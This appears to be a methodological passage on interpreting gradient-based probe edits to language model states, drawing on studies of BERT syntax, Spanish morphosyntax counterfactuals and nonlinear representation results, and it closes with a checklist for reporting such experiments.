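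Learned models are least reliable for combinations that are rare in their training data. Experimenters often want gradient edits for these cases, such as an Othello board that no game can reach. Even a moderate shift from the training data can make a learned model less reliable. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the base version of Llama 8B. Using it to correct unedited states raised the loss by 0.051 on the base version and by 0.086 on the chat version.

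An edited state's closeness to natural states doesn't prove that the model used its normal mechanism, since edits that worked through planted pathways were often closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Grant and colleagues caution that reducing the distance "only reduces the risk surface". Once an edit has been optimized to reduce some distance, a low value of that distance is weak evidence that the state is natural, so the experimenter needs a different measure to check the result.

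Applying the correction to unedited sentences first helps separate its effects from those of the edit. After the correction, BERT should still predict "opens" at [MASK] in the "boy" sentence and "open" in the "boys" sentence, and validation probes should give the same answers for both nouns as before. If the correction changes the prediction for the natural "boys" sentence from "open" to "opens", its effect on an edited state will be hard to interpret.

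## What a changed or unchanged output allows one to conclude

Suppose an experimenter takes BERT's state for the sentence about the boy and the keys, edits it toward "plural", and runs the remaining layers. The verb may change as predicted, the output may change in some other way, the model may get worse in general, or the output may stay the same. Each outcome has several possible causes.

| Outcome | Competing explanations | Checks that help |
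|---|---|---|
| "Open" becomes more likely, as predicted | The edit changed a correlated property, such as the number of "keys"; it acted on the verb directly; it activated a hidden pathway | Validation probes; other words that depend on number; clamping later units |
| The output changes in another way | The edit changed several properties; the state left the natural region; the hypothesis predicts the wrong effect | An edit toward the opposite value; the state from a real "boys" sentence |
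| The model becomes worse in general | The edit removed information the model needs; it damaged the state | Random edits of the same length; predictions that don't depend on number |
| Nothing changes | The model doesn't use number; it reads number from other features; the edit was too small; later layers undid it; the output measure is insensitive | Longer edits; other probes; the same kind of edit for a property that the model certainly uses |

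Of the four outcomes, an unchanged output is the hardest to interpret. A predicted change is usually the most informative, because there is no reason to expect general damage to favor the predicted word.

### A positive result with ambiguous sentences

Tucker and colleagues found both changed and unchanged outputs in one experiment. They used four sets of sentences that can each be read in two ways, two sets for a BERT model that fills in masked words and two for a BERT model that answers questions.

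| Model | Sentences | Example | What the reading decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word | 243 | "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling." | "Was" or "were" |
| Masked-word | 60 | "When the dog scratched the vet [MASK] ran." | An adverb such as "immediately", or a noun or pronoun such as "she" |
| Question-answering | 192 | "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge." | Whether the women were desperate too |
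| Question-answering | 144 | "The girl saw the boy with the telescope." | Who had the telescope |

A syntax tree links each word to the word it depends on. A depth probe predicts how many links separate a word from the top of the tree, and a distance probe predicts how many separate two words. In a common type of tree, "boy" and "dog" are one link apart if they are the joint subject of "were", and three links apart if only the dog was falling. An edit toward the plural reading is therefore meant to lower the distance that the distance probe predicts between them.

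Edits made with distance probes shifted the masked-word predictions toward the intended reading, and nonlinear distance probes worked better than linear ones. Edits made with depth probes had no consistent effect, although the probes predicted depth well. Tucker and colleagues concluded that the model appears to use a distance-based representation of syntax.

The edits had no size limit, so they may have moved the states far from natural ones. Comparing edits toward the two readings separates the effect of the target from an effect that any edit would have. Suppose plural verbs have a probability of 60 percent without an edit, 66 percent after an edit toward the plural reading, and 50 percent after an edit toward the singular one. The two edits average 58 percent, and the target moves the probability 8 percentage points up or down from there. The average is also 2 points below the unedited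 probability, a shift that doesn't depend on the target and may be a sign of damage.

Such shifts may have occurred in the sentences about the vet. At layers 5 to 19, adverbs were significantly more likely after edits toward the adverb reading than after edits toward the noun reading. But edits toward the adverb reading made adverbs significantly more likely than they were without an edit only at layers 4 to 13. At layers 14 to 19, the two edits still had different effects, but there is no clear evidence that the edit toward the adverb reading made adverbs more likely.

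The way Tucker and colleagues measured the output can also hide damage. For the "was" or "were" sentences, they considered only five candidate words and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. If an edit lowered the combined probability of these words from 90 percent to 1 percent, the rescaled numbers could still look normal. Reporting the combined probability as well would reveal the drop.

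Another problem is that the edits changed the states of all the words, including [MASK]. In the adverb reading of the sentence about the vet, the masked word itself has an adverb's position in the tree. The edit may therefore have encoded the kind of word to predict directly in the state for [MASK], so that the later layers did not have to compute it from the structure of the sentence. An experimenter could test this by editing every state except the one for [MASK]. If the prediction still shifts, the later layers must be using information from the other words.

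The 243 sentences are all the combinations of three options in each of five positions in a single template. Because they share most of their words and structure, a consistent effect across them is much weaker evidence than it would be across 243 unrelated sentences.

### A null result that a different probe reversed

Tucker and colleagues suspected that the question-answering model doesn't use syntax, both because it barely responded to the edits and because the syntax trees implied by the edited states had the intended structure. But those trees are built from a distance probe's output, and the edit is designed to change that output, so the trees don't show that the edit changed the features that later layers use.

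A follow-up, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022), investigated whether a model may store the same syntactic information more than once. In the smaller version of BERT, the researchers estimated how much information the states at layer 4 contain about a word's depth in the syntax tree. For the question-answering model, the estimates were 2.7 nats (a unit of information) from the first 384 coordinates, 2.8 from the other 384, and 2.8 from all 768, so each half contains almost all the information about depth that the whole does.

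An edit that produces an unnatural state can give a false null result. Suppose a state consists of two copies of the same number, which is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. A probe that reads only the second copy is perfectly accurate. An edit along its gradient changes a singular state from (−1, −1) to (−1, 1), which is unnatural because the two copies always agree in natural states. If the later layers read only the first copy, the verb stays singular. Multiplying the gradient by the covariance of natural states would prevent this error by moving both copies together.

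As a different remedy, the follow-up trained its probes with dropout, repeatedly setting a random selection of their inputs to zero so that they could not rely on one copy alone. The researchers then switched dropout off and edited the states as before. With these probes, depth-based edits also shifted the masked-word model's predictions, and the question-answering model responded much more strongly. Dropout made the probes worse at predicting syntax, so greater accuracy doesn't explain the larger effects.

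The question-answering model in the follow-up was smaller than the original one, so the new results don't prove that the earlier null result was false. But standard probes still had only small or noisy effects in the new model, so it was the change of probe that revealed the effect. The effect was largest in a new set of sentences such as "I saw the men and the women were tall", and smaller in the two sentence types from the original experiment.

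The larger effects with dropout probes may also be due to longer edits. Tucker and colleagues compared dropout and standard probes after edits that reached the same probe loss, so the edits could differ in length. In the example with two copies, an edit using a probe that reads their average moves the state from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), a distance of 2.8, compared with 2 for a probe that reads one copy. Random edits as long as the dropout edits would show how much of the effect is due to length.

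They also improved the question-answering model's answers to 288 questions about sentences such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green" by editing its states toward the correct syntax tree. General damage can hardly explain this improvement. With the highest dropout rates, however, performance declined again when they continued the edit to the lowest probe losses. They suspect that these edits produced states outside the model's usual range, but didn't test this. Someone who looked only at the strongest edits would see part of this decline and might wrongly conclude that syntactic information harms the model's performance.

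### Null results that remain

Edits made with dropout probes showed no effect in two BERT models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Edits toward different readings never shifted the probabilities by more than 1 percentage point. But both models always answered that the second sentence follows, and a probability near 100 percent can barely change even when the odds change a lot. If an edit divides the odds of an answer by about 7, a probability of 99.9 percent falls only to 99.3 percent, while one of 60 percent falls to 17 percent. Measuring the change in log-odds would avoid this problem.

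One of these models had extra training on sentences designed to require syntax, and it answered 99 percent of questions about such sentences correctly. Editing its states toward the correct syntax tree made no difference, but there was hardly any room for improvement. Editing them toward a wrong tree would be a better test, because if the model still answered correctly, it would be more plausible that it relies on something other than the syntax the probe reads.

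More recently, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, first released in July 2026, tested seven ways of choosing a direction, and none consistently made correct answers more frequent. The model was Ouro, which has 2.6 billion parameters and passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The seven directions came from the gradient of a probe's score, the probe's weights, the same weights scaled to a calibrated length, the average difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, and three small trained networks.

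The probe's gradient did no better than a random direction, but the comparison used only 18 scored results. If about 45 percent of answers are correct, a success rate based on 18 answers has a standard error of 12 percentage points. In one of the larger tests, with 12 tasks and four answers to each, steering with the best-trained network produced 23 correct answers out of 48, steering in a random direction produced 22, and no steering produced 21.

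The edits were also tiny. Most changed a typical coordinate by about 0.0003, and the calibrated ones changed it by up to 0.016. An edit can be large enough to change some words but too small to change whether the answer is right. The paper lists small edits among the possible explanations, along with nonlinear effects in later passes and the lack of any training that ties these directions to success.

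The property "the answer will be correct" also has no clear target state, because a correct answer to a logic question depends on many separate steps. A positive control would make a null result for this property more informative. The experimenter could apply edits of the same length to a property that the model certainly uses, such as which of two facts the question states, and check that the answers change. If they don't, the method is too weak to support any conclusion about correctness.

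### Comparing the edit with real sentences

An interchange intervention replaces the [MASK] state with the one from the "boys" version of the sentence, which shows how a natural state with the intended value affects the verb. If this swap changes the verb but the gradient edit doesn't, the edit probably missed the features BERT uses. If the edit changes the verb but the swap doesn't, the edit may have activated a hidden pathway, or the swap may have had two effects that cancelled out. If neither changes the verb, BERT may get the subject's number from other tokens.

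The swap requires a matched pair of sentences, and even a good pair usually differs in more than one way. For the ambiguous sentence about the boy and the dog, the experimenter could force one reading by adding a comma before "and" and favor the other by adding "both" before "the boy". These additions also change the states in ways unrelated to the reading. Replacing the states of all tokens at a layer doesn't help either, because the model would then continue as if it had been given the other sentence.

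The experimenter can also make the change in the text and run the whole model again. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) automates this for Spanish. Its program uses a sentence's syntax tree to find the words that must agree with a noun, then changes the noun and those words and leaves the rest of the sentence the same. For example, "El programador talentoso" (the talented male programmer) becomes "La programadora talentosa" (the talented female programmer).

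Amini and colleagues used the pairs to compute the average difference between the model's states for the two versions of a sentence, then added it to the state of a masked word in a multilingual RoBERTa model. The edit brought the model's predictions 56 to 86 percent closer to its predictions for the actual rewritten sentence, depending on the property and the type of word. An average difference between unmatched sentences did slightly worse for gender but slightly better for number. An experimenter could test a probe-gradient edit in the same way, which would be a much stricter test than checking whether one verb changed.

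Ordinary probes that predicted the noun's gender from a state summarizing the whole sentence were more than 90 percent accurate on the original sentences, but only about 60 percent accurate when the test included the rewritten ones. They apparently relied on the topic of the sentence or other clues that usually accompany gender. An edit along such a probe's gradient would change these clues too. Adding rewritten sentences to the training data would discourage the probe from using them.

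Text edits also introduce errors. A native speaker judged only 73 of 100 rewritten sentences to be correct. The method needs an accurate syntax tree, and for gender it works only with nouns for people and animals, because other nouns, such as the Spanish "puente" (bridge), have a fixed gender. It can also produce odd sentences, such as one about a man giving birth. Even a perfect text edit shows only the total effect of the property on the output, whereas the gradient edit is supposed to test which internal state carries that effect.

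When a model writes longer texts, chance also affects the output, because the model draws each word at random from its predicted probabilities. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers random draws that could have led to a given text and reuses them after the model's internal representations have been edited. An edit meant to change only whether a noun is singular or plural should then make no other difference to the text, but even a precise edit can lead to further differences, because one changed word alters the context for all the words after it.

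### Turning an edited state back into text

If no matched sentence exists, the experimenter can try to identify the text that the edited state resembles. *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) did this with short biographies. It used one network to turn each biography into a single vector, changed the gender encoded in that vector, and trained a second network to turn vectors back into text. It tested average-based edits and an erasure method, but not edits that use probe gradients.

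The edits usually changed the gender that readers perceived. Readers described 3 percent of the women's biographies as about a man before one edit and 82 percent afterward. After the erasure method, they described 66 percent as about a man and only 8 percent as unclear. Removing gender from the state therefore mostly produced male biographies, which suggests that this kind of text has no obvious equivalent of "no gender".

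The texts can also reveal unintended changes. In one example, a male lawyer's biography mentioned a range of legal issues without naming any. The edited version described a woman whose work included bankruptcy and family law, and the year of an award had changed. Some of these changes may come from the network that writes the text, since its reconstructions were simpler and more predictable than the originals even without an edit. The experimenter should therefore compare the edited text with a reconstruction from the unedited state, not with the original biography.

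Fluent text doesn't show that the edited state is natural, because the second network was trained to produce biographies and tends to produce one for any vector. Its text may also fail to reflect the unusual part of the edit that affects the language model. To check for this, the experimenter can turn the text back into a vector and measure its distance from the edited state. If this distance is much larger than for unedited states, the text is a poor description of the edit. The method also requires a suitable network for each kind of state. Avitan and colleagues worked with vectors that summarize a whole text, which are quite different from BERT's state for one [MASK] token.

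### Repeating the edit with other probes and sentences

Training several probes separately is easier than any of these comparisons. If edits made with probes that differ in random initialization, training sentences and architecture all produce the predicted verb, a peculiarity of one probe is an unlikely explanation. If only some edits do, the model may store the property more than once, and little can be concluded from the other probes' null results. As with validation probes, agreement among these probes is not evidence that the edited states are natural.

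Testing an edit on types of sentences that were not used to derive it can show whether it changes a general property. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* trained linear classifiers on one type of relative clause and applied the resulting edits to sentences with other types. To a considerable extent, the edits still affected the verb as English grammar predicts. The training sentences were all in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural, so the classifiers could hardly have learned the verb's number instead of the clause boundary.

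That experiment also shows why a probe's accuracy isn't enough to conclude that a model uses the information the probe finds. Every layer of the BERT models contained information about clause boundaries, but only edits in the middle layers changed the verb in the way the grammar predicts. The experiment used AlterRep to make the edits, but the same transfer test would work for gradient edits.

### How flexible a probe may be

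More flexible methods can find features that linear ones miss, but they can also find an apparent match between a model and a hypothesis when there is none. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for a generalization of DAS that allows any reversible transformation in place of the rotation. Under certain assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the same task as the network, there is a transformation that makes the network's response to every swap agree with the algorithm's.

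The main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different states and that, at every layer, some state leads to each possible output. Under the first assumption, the transformation can recover the input from the state and therefore compute whatever the algorithm would compute. A swap often creates a combination of values that no input produces. No particular state has to represent this combination, so the transformation can map it to one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

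Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find such transformations. They used the same kind of two-name sentences as Makelov and colleagues and tested whether Pythia models follow an algorithm that keeps track of the order of the names. With a flexible transformation, every swap gave the answer that the algorithm predicts, even in untrained models with random weights. The swaps therefore showed nothing about how a trained model does the task. However, the transformation failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data.

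A predicted change in output is still informative when the edit follows a nonlinear probe's gradient, because the probe learns only to predict a label from the state, and nothing in that training favors edits that produce the right verb. The unrestricted transformation in these experiments learned from the model's output, so it could learn to produce the required answers, which makes a successful swap weaker evidence. The experiments therefore don't show that nonlinear probes can make any model appear to use any property.

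The result does have a weaker implication for nonlinear probes. If every input produces a different state, a flexible enough probe can compute almost any property of the input, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what the model uses. If the experimenter tries many architectures, layers and values of ε and keeps the combination with the largest effect on the output, this selection brings back some of the problem that Sutter and colleagues describe.

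Two of the tests that Sutter and colleagues used are also useful for nonlinear probes. The experimenter can repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best settings, on a copy of the model with random weights. If the edits produce the predicted change there too, the result is weak evidence of what the trained model has learned. The experimenter can also test the edits on nouns that were absent from the probe's training data. The theorem doesn't show that models encode information linearly, so it is no reason to use only linear probes. Sutter and colleagues found that linear transformations followed a model's actual ability more closely during training, but acknowledged that they have no formal argument for preferring linear transformations.

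### What to report

A report on a gradient-based intervention should include at least the following:

- **Edit size:** the length of the edit, compared with the distance between matching natural states, and the results at several lengths.
- **Natural baselines:** the edited state's distance from natural states with the intended value, and the output those states produce.
- **Random control:** the effect of random edits of the same length.
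- **Selectivity:** how much the edit changed other properties, and which ones the experimenter tested.
- **Downstream check:** whether the effect remains when later units stay within their natural ranges, or why this test is impossible.
- **Contexts tested:** the sentences, layers and probes, including those where the edit had no effect.

The conclusion should then be no broader than these results. For the masked-word experiment by Tucker and colleagues, this claim is too strong:

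"BERT uses the syntax of a sentence to choose the verb."

The evidence supports a narrower one:

We edited BERT's states for 243 sentences from one template, following the gradient of a three-layer distance probe. At layers 4 to 21, edits toward the plural reading made plural verbs more likely than edits toward the singular reading did. The later layers therefore respond to features that carry syntactic information, at least in these edited states. We don't know how much those features contribute to BERT's predictions from unedited states.
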